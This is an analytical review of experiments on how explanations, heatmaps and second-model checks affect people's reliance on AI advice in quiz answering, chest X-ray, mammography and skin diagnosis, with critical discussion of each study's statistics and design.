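Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether or not it was right. Without sources, explanations raised agreement from 67% to 78% for right answers and from 78% to 83% for wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

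Some explanations contradicted the answer they were meant to support. For example, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts only about half of them in Brazil.

| Explanation for a wrong answer | People who agreed with the answer |
|---|---|
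| Consistent | 83% |
| Contradictory | 70% |

The difference was significant (p = .002), and 19 participants wrote that contradictions had led them to disagree with Theta. But most people still accepted the wrong answer when its own explanation contained the evidence against it. Kim's team suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions so that readers don't have to notice them on their own.

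The evidence for an effect of contradictions has two weaknesses. Contradictions arose naturally in only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so people may have found those three answers less believable for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject right answers with faulty explanations.

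A later experiment addressed the first weakness by deliberately varying consistency. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people again relied less on inconsistent answers, relying on them 62% of the time. People who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines relied less on inconsistent answers.

Checking outside sources helped more directly, but participants clicked a link in only about a quarter of the cases where Theta gave them. On questions that Theta got wrong, those who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference suggests a possible drawback of the relation-level diagram in Villavicencio's experiment, which made people less likely to consult links.

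### Asking a second model

A reader who suspects that a chatbot is repeating its own mistake could ask another chatbot, but that helps only if the second one makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

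| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave different answers only about 40% of the time, compared with about 67% if they had picked their wrong options at random. In the other 60% or so of cases, a reader comparing their answers would see agreement and have no warning that both were wrong.

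Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more wrong answers. But choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models were also more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A reader who uses two of these models will see fewer wrong answers overall, but the remaining mistakes will be harder to notice because the models are less likely to disagree.

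The same problem arises when one language model checks another's answers. When the researchers used a model as a judge, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so overestimated the accuracy of weaker models. A label such as "checked by a second AI" could therefore lead readers to trust answers that both models got wrong.

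## Heatmaps beside wrong advice: three X-ray experiments

A contradiction in a language model's explanation can alert readers to a wrong answer. Designers hope that saliency heatmaps can do the same for medical images. If an AI answers "pneumonia" and the heatmap's red area lies over the patient's shoulder, the doctor has good reason to doubt the answer.

Three experiments tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from wrong AI advice, and their results seem to conflict. Heatmaps did not significantly protect hospital clinicians. Among medical students and doctors who were not specialist radiologists, the effect depended on the quality of the heatmap. Breast radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they also saw heatmaps.

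### Red over the bones

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, US regulators had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians could review it. Jabbour's team tested whether clinicians could catch a faulty model through such a review.

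The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read about nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous breathing problem. Each description included symptoms, lab results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that each of three conditions had contributed: pneumonia, heart failure, or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

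Participants judged the first two patients without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. For the next six, participants also saw an AI's ratings. Standard models rated three of these patients, and models the researchers had trained to be biased rated the other three. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the X-rays.

One biased model gave a high pneumonia rating to any patient aged 80 or older. Developers can create this kind of fault by accident. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model trained on data in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn that women are at lower risk.

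A network can pick up signs of age from an X-ray because bones lose density as people get older. The heatmaps for this model therefore highlighted areas of low bone density. Pneumonia, a lung infection, usually appears on an X-ray as a white patch where fluid has replaced air. A doctor who sees red over the bones can infer that the model responded to something other than pneumonia and that its rating should carry little weight.

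Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the biased models. The table shows changes in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

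Heatmaps reduced the harm from biased models by only 2.3 points, which was not significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour described them as having "seemingly no effect" on over-reliance. That is slightly too strong, because the interval includes effects large enough to undo more than half of the harm. But if most participants had noticed the bones marked in red and ignored the advice, accuracy would have stayed close to the baseline.

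According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss was in specificity, the share of people without a condition whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Participants diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. A model that rates pneumonia as likely in everyone over 80 would lead to this mistake.

To get from a red area to a better diagnosis, a clinician has to know that red marks what influenced the model, notice that the red is in the wrong place, conclude that the model's reason is a bad one, and then set its rating aside. Someone who thinks that red marks disease, or that a vivid map means a confident model, could see the same picture as support for the model's diagnosis. Jabbour gives a similar explanation, that clinicians must understand both what heatmaps are meant to communicate and what a particular one shows.

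Heatmaps might still be worth showing if biased advice is rare. Let $b$ be the share of patients who get biased advice. From the estimates in the table, the average change in accuracy is

$$2.9(1-b) - 11.3b$$

without heatmaps and

$$4.4(1-b) - 9.1b$$

with them. The AI then does more harm than good if more than 20% of its advice is biased, or more than 33% with heatmaps. The difference between these thresholds is uncertain, since it depends on effects that could be due to chance. In either case, a hospital would gain more by finding the biased model before clinicians use it.

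The participants were younger than average and worked in treatment, not radiology. Specialists who understand heatmaps better might have noticed the problem more often.

### How accurate heatmaps are

The red area over the bones correctly showed that the model was bad. A red area can also be in the wrong place because the heatmap method is unreliable, and researchers were already testing for this before the three experiments.

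Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and made new heatmaps. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its heatmaps should look different from the trained network's. Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a method that produces sharp outlines of objects, stayed much the same. Their outlines came largely from edges in the image, so a crisp outline around a nodule could impress a doctor even though an untrained network would have produced it too.

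Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can depend on what the network learned and still miss the disease. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating ten common abnormalities on chest X-rays. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. Its maps fell furthest short of the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, and they were more accurate when the model was more confident.

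The link with confidence somewhat supports the hope that doubtful answers come with visibly worse heatmaps. But the link is a tendency across many images, so it is less helpful to a doctor judging a single image. If the red is in the wrong place, the network may have used irrelevant evidence, or its decision may have been sound and the heatmap inaccurate.

Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' judgments also can't show whether the map or the model is at fault. The maps in Jabbour's experiment would score very badly because they highlighted bones, where radiologists don't look for pneumonia. But they accurately showed what a bad model was relying on, so their disagreement with radiologists was a warning about the model.

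### Good and poor explanations for right and wrong advice

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues studied what happens when the quality of a heatmap doesn't match the quality of the advice. They recruited 85 medical students and doctors, mainly from the UK and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Participants first had to pass a test with three X-rays. The best-scoring fifth were paid double.

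Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays:

- the AI's advice alone;
- the advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- the advice with a written explanation;
- the advice with both.

Each participant saw the displays in a random order. The researchers presented each display as a different AI, although the same network had classified all the images.

The AI's advice was a single finding, such as "pneumonia", and it was right for 70% of the X-rays. Its mistakes were therefore all false alarms, findings the patient did not have. Participants answered whether the suggested finding was definitely, maybe or not present.

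Three experienced radiologists had decided beforehand whether the advice was right and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. For wrong advice, they rated how well the explanation pointed to features relevant to the suggested finding, so an explanation of wrong advice could still get a high rating. For example, an AI might mistake pneumonia for bleeding in the lungs, and its heatmap might cover a real white patch that bleeding can also cause.

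Kayser's team called an explanation good if its rating was in the upper half and poor otherwise. This gives four combinations, each with an example from the study.

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | Convincing: the AI correctly suggests pneumonia | Confusing: the AI correctly suggests aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) |
| **Wrong advice** | Misleading: the AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the air sacs | Revealing: the AI wrongly suggests atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) |

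A convincing explanation gives people a reason to accept correct advice, and a revealing one gives them a reason to reject wrong advice. In both cases, the explanation is as good or as bad as the advice. In the confusing and misleading cases it isn't, so someone who judges the advice by its explanation will make a mistake.

Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays, but this average combined effects in opposite directions. When the quality of a heatmap did not match the advice, people were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than with no explanation (p < .05). With the same kind of mismatch, heatmaps and text together lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, a drop that was not quite significant (p = .06). When heatmaps and text together did match the advice, they raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation (p < .005), although another passage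 in the paper gives this gain as 4.3 points.

The benefit of matching heatmaps on their own was smaller. Heatmaps with text beat no explanation by 6.3 points and heatmaps alone by 4.5, which leaves a gain of about 1.8 points for heatmaps alone. If $m$ is the share of cases in which the heatmap matches the advice, heatmaps improve accuracy on average only when

$$1.8m > 4.9(1-m),$$

which means in more than about 73% of cases. This is a rough estimate from uncertain figures, but it shows why an occasional mismatch can cancel the benefit of many good maps.

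Mismatches were probably more common in the experiment than they would be in practice. Wrong advice usually comes with much poorer explanations than right advice, but Kayser's team chose cases so that every level of explanation quality appeared often. To predict whether heatmaps would help, a hospital would need to know how often the quality of its own model's explanations matches the correctness of the advice.

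Participants' ratings support the idea that poor heatmaps can expose the AI's mistakes. When people correctly rejected the AI's advice, they found heatmaps more useful the less correct information the maps contained. Poor text explanations did not have this effect. Kayser's team also asked people after every X-ray how useful the explanation was for deciding whether the AI was right. That question may prompt people to use a heatmap as a check, and clinicians would not normally be asked it at work.

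The study compared many pairs of displays, which made it more likely that some differences would look significant by chance. After a correction for this, some differences were no longer significant, but the benefit of heatmaps and text together in matching cases remained. The 4.9-point loss is less certain than that gain. It is also somewhat uncertain which advice was wrong, because the three radiologists agreed with one another only moderately, even after the researchers removed the most disputed X-rays.

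### Why text was more persuasive than heatmaps

Written explanations led to more over-reliance than heatmaps. When the advice was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with only text than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When wrong advice came with good text, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

Text helped in the opposite situation, when the advice was right but poorly explained. People were then 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because they accepted the advice anyway. Overall, they agreed with the AI on 67.3% of X-rays with text and 63.8% with the other displays. Like Display A in the example of a hundred cases, text increased agreement more than it improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

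Kayser's team suggest that people may trust written explanations because they sound assertive and human. The way the network produced them may also have contributed. It first predicted a finding, then generated an explanation for it in language learned from real radiology reports, so a wrong prediction of pneumonia still came with a professional-sounding case for pneumonia. Explanations produced this way will nearly always sound relevant, whereas a heatmap can highlight an area outside the lungs.

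Readers can compare a heatmap with the text. If the text describes a white patch at the base of the left lung but the heatmap's red area is at the top of the right lung, at least one of them must be wrong. This could be why the combination did better than text alone, though the experiment did not test how people compared the two.

On average, participants ranked text first, although it increased over-reliance the most. They ranked the combination second and heatmaps last, slightly below no explanation. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was about 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. People spent 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 40 with a heatmap and 43 with text or both.

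### Mammograms with altered advice

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. Between March and June 2024, six breast radiologists in Milan each read 200 mammograms (breast X-rays) under three conditions: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The sessions were at least a month apart to reduce the chance that readers would remember the images.

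The AI gave its recommendations on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to a follow-up scan, while category 4 means "suspicious" and usually leads to a biopsy. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers changed the recommendation by one category without telling the radiologists. They wanted advice that was wrong but plausible, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

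Six radiologists each received 60 altered recommendations, making 360 decisions in each AI session. In half of them, the radiologist saw the recommendation before reading the mammogram, and Pesapane's team counted it as automation bias if the radiologist then followed the wrong advice. In the other half, the radiologist first assessed the mammogram alone, and the team counted how often radiologists switched from a correct assessment to the AI's wrong one.

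| | AI alone | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Gave up a correct assessment for wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The figures for abandoned assessments show the AI's influence more clearly. A reader who sees the advice first and chooses the same wrong category might have made that mistake without it, but one who changes a correct assessment after seeing the advice probably did so because of it.

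On the mammograms with unaltered recommendations, the radiologists were right 86.2% of the time alone and 90.1% of the time with the AI and heatmaps. They therefore seem to have kept the benefit of good advice while following less of the bad advice, rather than becoming suspicious of everything the AI recommended.

When wrong advice appeared first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of cases without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The two most experienced followed it in 30.0% of cases without heatmaps and about one in six with them. Each group had only two people, so these figures may reflect the individuals more than the effect of experience.

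The reduction may also be smaller than it appears in the raw counts, which give an odds ratio of about 0.38. In a statistical model that adjusted for other influences, heatmaps multiplied the odds of automation bias by 0.56 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.71). From the starting rate of 36.1%, the adjusted ratio would lower automation bias to about 24%, rather than the 17.8% in the raw counts.

### Where the heatmaps came from

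When a deployed model makes a mistake, its wrong answer and its heatmap come from the same calculation. Pesapane's team created most of their wrong advice by hand. If they changed only the category and kept the model's original heatmap, the heatmap could contradict the altered advice in a way that a real one would not. It is unclear from AuntMinnieEurope's account whether they did this or made new heatmaps.

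Suppose the model detects a cluster of calcium specks, which can be a sign of cancer, and correctly recommends category 4. The researchers change the recommendation to 3 but leave the heatmap's red area over the specks. A radiologist looks there, recognises the specks and rejects the advice. If the model had really missed the specks, its heatmap would probably have been red somewhere else, and the radiologist would not have had this clue.

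The contradiction would be weaker when the researchers raised a category than when they lowered it. Most software rescales heatmaps, so a harmless spot that the model placed in category 2 could look just as red beside an altered recommendation of 3. If the original heatmaps caused the gain, it should have been larger for lowered categories. Researchers could check this by reporting results for raised and lowered categories separately.

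If the team made new heatmaps for the altered categories, the result is better evidence that readers can use heatmaps to catch mistakes. Even then, most of the wrong advice would come from a model that had analysed the mammogram correctly, since Grad-CAM would still use the same internal features. A model that fails on a real case may have no useful features to highlight.

### The order of the sessions

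AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential. If all six radiologists read the mammograms first alone, then with the AI and finally with heatmaps, they were seeing each image for the third time in the heatmap condition. By then they could have remembered some of the cases or become better at this kind of test.

The specialists could also have learned to distrust the AI. It gave altered advice on 30% of the mammograms, and a specialist who noticed several strange recommendations in the second session might have read the third set more critically even without heatmaps. That effect would then be mistaken for a benefit of the heatmaps. The same problem made it hard to interpret the improvement among the German hospital staff, who always saw the display with past forecasts last.

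Practice could explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, because it would have to be very effective to halve the rate of bias, especially after a month's break. If the heatmaps also came from the original answers, that would add to the effect of practice. Jabbour's team avoided this problem by randomly assigning different people to see heatmaps or not, and Kayser's by varying the order. Pesapane's team could also have varied the order, by giving three of the six radiologists the heatmaps before the session with advice alone.

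### Why the results differ

The experiments varied in more than the display.

| | Jabbour and colleagues | Kayser and colleagues | Pesapane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 457 hospital clinicians | 85 medical students and doctors | 6 breast radiologists |
| Images | Chest X-rays, with full descriptions of patients | Chest X-rays, with brief context | Mammograms |
| Source of wrong advice | Models trained to be biased | A model's ordinary mistakes | Researchers altered the advice |
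| Heatmap beside wrong advice | On areas unrelated to the disease | Sometimes good, sometimes poor | Possibly from the original answer |
| Comparison | Between people, at random | Within people, in random order | Within people, in successive sessions |
| Main result for heatmaps | No significant protection | Harm when quality and advice did not match | Wrong advice followed about half as often |

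The most important difference is probably what a reader could learn from the heatmap. Red over the bones showed that Jabbour's model had a bad reason for its rating, but not whether the patient had pneumonia. An 82-year-old with low bone density might well have it. A clinician who rejected the rating had to rely on their own judgement, which was right 73% of the time, so at best the heatmaps could undo the harm from the biased advice.

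If the heatmaps in Pesapane's experiment came from the model's original answer, they may also have directed radiologists to the abnormality that justified the right category. The radiologists would then have seen an altered category alongside a mostly sound heatmap.

Location is also more useful for some questions than for others. A radiologist reading a mammogram often has to judge one particular spot, so a heatmap that marks it is highly relevant. The findings in Kayser's study are harder to tell apart by location, because pneumonia, bleeding, inhaled fluid and a partly collapsed lung can all make an area of the lung look white. A heatmap over that area fits several diagnoses, including wrong ones.

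Expertise may have helped Pesapane's radiologists, who could compare the red area with the tissue underneath, but it can't be the whole explanation. In another mammography experiment, summarised by Veterinary View Box, a newsletter for veterinary radiologists, radiologists tended to follow both right and wrong AI suggestions, with or without heatmaps. A newsletter summary is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the more rigorous studies of clinicians covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, in which heatmaps improved accuracy little or not at all.

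The experiments also measured different outcomes. Jabbour's and Kayser's teams measured accuracy, while Pesapane's team mainly reported how often readers followed altered advice. A radiologist who rejects a wrong category 3 could still choose a wrong category 5, which would count as resisting the AI but would not be a correct decision.

Rates of over-reliance also depend heavily on how an experiment presents the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.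 Readers in a hospital are also likely to see long runs of correct advice, so they may be less alert to mistakes than Pesapane's radiologists, who received altered advice in almost a third of cases. Half of the mammograms in Pesapane's experiment showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

Jabbour's and Kayser's experiments are the better guide for a hospital that wants to know whether heatmaps will protect its staff from a model's own mistakes, because in both, the wrong answer and the heatmap came from the same model. Jabbour's experiment was larger and used random assignment, but it tested an extreme fault, while Kayser's covered more ordinary mistakes.

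Researchers could test the main explanation directly by showing radiologists mammograms that a model really misreads, in three versions: no heatmap, the model's own heatmap, and a heatmap from a second model that reads the image correctly. If only the last version reduced over-reliance, Pesapane's result would be weak evidence about heatmaps from a single faulty model.

### When the AI misses something

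Most of this evidence concerns false alarms. All the wrong advice in Kayser's experiment suggested a finding that was absent, and Jabbour's biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients did not have. Missed disease is a different problem, because the reader may never look at the part of the X-ray that shows it.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

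A heatmap might make this worse. If the AI has missed a tumour, the red area is likely to be somewhere else, and rescaling can make it bright even if the model found nothing important there. The reader may then look at the red area instead of the tumour. None of the three experiments isolated this situation, so a hospital can't assume that a heatmap that helps with false alarms will also help with missed cancers.

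AuntMinnieEurope suggests that a safer procedure may require radiologists to read the image and record their assessment before they see the AI's advice. They would then search the whole image without the AI's influence. But in Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who had already made a first assessment were swayed about as often as those who saw the advice first (34% of cases versus 36%). Reading first can help a radiologist find the tumour, but they must still be willing to disagree when the AI reports nothing there.

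## Skin diagnosis: lay people and doctors with the same displays

The X-ray and mammography experiments differed in too many ways to show how much a reader's expertise matters. Xu, Hu and colleagues gave the same four displays to lay people and to primary care doctors in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, which the journal *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The detailed figures come from their 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*.

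### Two tasks and four displays

The 623 lay participants took a tutorial on the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and then decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The 153 doctors had the harder task of giving a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain what they saw. For each photograph, they typed their three most likely diagnoses into a text box that suggested names from a list of 445 skin diseases.

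Everyone judged 12 photographs. The AI was right on 10 of them for each lay person and on about 9.5, on average, for each doctor. Xu's team randomly assigned each participant one display:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation;
- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis as the prediction;
- a short written explanation from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI language model that can process images.

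The researchers gave GPT-4V the prediction and asked it to explain the reasons, rather than to make its own diagnosis. The similar photographs also had to match the predicted diagnosis. Both displays could therefore only support the prediction, even when it was wrong.

About half of each group gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and the others saw the AI's answer from the start. The changes in accuracy below come only from those who answered on their own first, roughly 80 lay people and 19 doctors per display.

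### Lay people followed the AI, right or wrong

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

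The more a display helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Lay people gained overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If $p$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, and people react as they did in the experiment, written explanations raise accuracy only when

$$13.4p > 21.1(1-p),$$

which means when the AI is right more than 61% of the time. For the prediction and confidence alone, the threshold is almost the same, at 63%. Written explanations worked much like Display A in the example of a hundred cases.

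There is moderate evidence that written explanations differ in effect from the simplest display. The gap between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong was 11.3 points wider with written explanations (p = .032). But neither the larger gain when the AI was right (p = .18) nor the larger loss when it was wrong (p = .11) was significant on its own.

Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles. With the AI, people's accuracy on these rose by 11.1 points, so they raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which was not significant.

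Lay people also seemed to pay little attention to the quality of the written explanations, which three dermatologists had rated. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, text raised accuracy about 11 points more than heatmaps and about 9 points more than similar photographs. Kayser's participants had likewise accepted correct advice more readily with poor text than with poor heatmaps.

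In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. The mole did have some irregular features, so a lay person who checked could think the explanation was right. The explanation may also have been persuasive partly because Xu's team had told GPT-4V to use the warning signs from the tutorial participants had just completed, which were the only criteria they knew. The team acknowledge that their instructions may also have made the explanations sound more confident.

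### What the doctors' results show

The doctors' first choice was right in 11.5% of cases before they saw the AI's prediction, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. The AI raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The gains for each display, adjusted for differences between participants, were as follows.

| Display | First choice right | One of three right |
|---|---|---|
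| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. This is true of their first-choice diagnoses, but the differences between displays were not significant. The 95% interval for written explanations compared with the prediction alone runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. When any of their three diagnoses could count as right, doctors gained most from heatmaps. The study gives no good evidence that explanations helped doctors, but it doesn't establish that they did harm.

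Zewe also reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any display, whereas lay people's fell by 15 to 21 percentage points. But doctors had very few right answers to lose. If people gave up a quarter of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, a group that started with 70% right would lose 17.5 points, while one that started with 11.5% would lose only about 3. The doctors in this comparison probably had about 20 right answers on the cases the AI got wrong, so a loss of this size would be hard to detect.

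A doctor also over-relies on the AI when they replace their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, but accuracy figures don't show this because the doctor was wrong both times. Counting how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better measure.

The doctors' final accuracy suggests that they were cautious about the AI in general. If they had accepted every prediction, their first choice would have been right in about 79% of cases, but it was right in only about 33%. They therefore rejected many of the AI's right answers, or ranked them second or third. Some of their apparent resistance to the AI's errors may be under-reliance on the AI.

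### Who counts as deferential

Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave no correct final answers on the cases the AI got wrong. Among lay people, the deferential group was less accurate on their own than the others (65.8% versus 72.5%). Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead.

Part of this result follows from the definition. If mistakes are independent, a lay person who ignores the AI completely and is right 60% of the time has a 16% chance of getting both of the AI's wrong cases wrong and being called deferential. For a lay person who is right 80% of the time, the chance is 4%. The label is even less informative for doctors, because a doctor who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time would be called deferential about three quarters of the time.

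The same problem affects the study's fairest test of expertise, which compared the doctors with 320 medical students on the same task. The share of deferential people was 6.7 points higher among students (p = .037) and 7.3 points higher among participants who knew less about skin disease (p = .005). Students may have followed the AI more, but the gaps could also arise because people who know more are more likely to be right when the AI is wrong, even if they follow it just as often.

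Comparing the doctors with lay people is even harder because their tasks differed. A lay person who rejected a wrong answer was automatically right, because there were only two options, while a doctor still had to find the right diagnosis among hundreds. The diseases and the wording of the explanations also differed. The study can show how each group used the displays on its own task, but both groups would have to judge the same moles to show how much of the difference between them came from expertise.

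Other evidence suggests that expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. Xu's team cite work outside dermatology in which such advice misled medical experts, including a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, even the most experienced radiologists followed some of the altered advice.

### Checking a diagnosis or forming one

Xu attributes the difference between the groups to how they use an explanation. Clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasons against their training, so they notice bad reasons. Lay people use the reasons to form an opinion and have little else to compare them with.

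The confidence ratings offer some support for this idea. Confidence matched accuracy more closely among doctors who saw written explanations than among doctors without AI (correlations of 0.49 and 0.08, p = .018). Among lay people, the explanations made this match worse when the AI was wrong. But the researchers did not observe how participants used the explanations, so other accounts remain possible.

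Having an answer in mind can't be the only cause, because the lay people who lost 21 points with written explanations had also answered before they saw the AI's prediction. They lacked the knowledge to test the AI's reasons. A doctor may know that some harmless moles are irregular too, but a lay person who has learned only that irregularity is a warning sign has no reason to question the explanation.

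### Explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning

If experts use explanations to check a diagnosis, they should benefit most from explanations they can verify. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system for this purpose. Fourteen dermatologists marked the features that distinguish melanomas from moles in 3,611 images, and the researchers trained a model to recognise them. The model classifies an image as melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma features, then names those features and outlines them in the image. Unlike GPT-4V's text, this explanation contains the findings that produced the classification.

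In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with its explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's answer and 73.2% with the explanations added. The difference between the last two was not significant (p = .34).

Confidence and trust rose much more clearly. Compared with the AI's answer alone, explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's diagnoses by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the AI more often overall. When the AI was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although this increase could be due to chance (p = .13).

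The extra trust did not depend on the AI's confidence. In the final phase, clinicians could see this calibrated confidence, but their average trust rating was 6.95 when confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low.

Clinicians with more experience in dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying device, tended to gain more from the explanations, though the correlation was weak (0.2, p = .03). Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the AI's answer alone and became less accurate when they also saw explanations. This is consistent with the idea that people need expertise to check an explanation, but not with a simple rule that experts should see only the prediction, as Xu's results might suggest.

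A later experiment did find that accuracy was higher with explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested an improved version of the system on 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed 16 images. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = .013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

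The gain of 2.8 points amounts to about half an image per dermatologist. Participants saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed with the AI's answer, so seeing the images again could explain some of the gain. The same order could have inflated the increases in trust and confidence in the 2023 study. Even so, the later result suggests that explanations may help specialists, particularly when they name features that specialists already use.

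### Answering before seeing the AI

If early advice shapes what people notice, asking for their own answer first might protect them from anchoring, the pull of an early suggestion. Xu's team tested this by varying whether people saw the AI's prediction before or after giving their own answer. Both groups made two decisions per photograph. For the group that saw the prediction first, the researchers hid it before the second decision and asked them to reconsider.

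| | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy when people answered first, compared with seeing the AI first | +0.5 points (−1.7 to 2.6) | −2.0 points (−9.1 to 5.0) |

Neither difference was significant. For lay people, the interval rules out a large effect on overall accuracy in either direction. For doctors, the interval is consistent with anything from a substantial drop in accuracy to a moderate improvement.

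Answering first may have made people less deferential. With each display, the share of lay people who were deferential was 7 to 10 percentage points lower when they answered first, but none of these differences was significant. Among doctors, the share was 12 points lower for those who saw written explanations (p = .15) and almost the same for those who saw only the prediction and confidence.

Xu's team called the results "clear evidence" for asking clinicians to answer first in the preprint, but wrote more cautiously in the published abstract that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The cautious wording fits the data better. Overall accuracy could also hide two opposite effects, if people who answer first accept fewer of the AI's mistakes but also reject more of its right answers. The skin cancer screening experiment gives some reason to expect the second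 effect, because people who were surer of their first answer switched less often.

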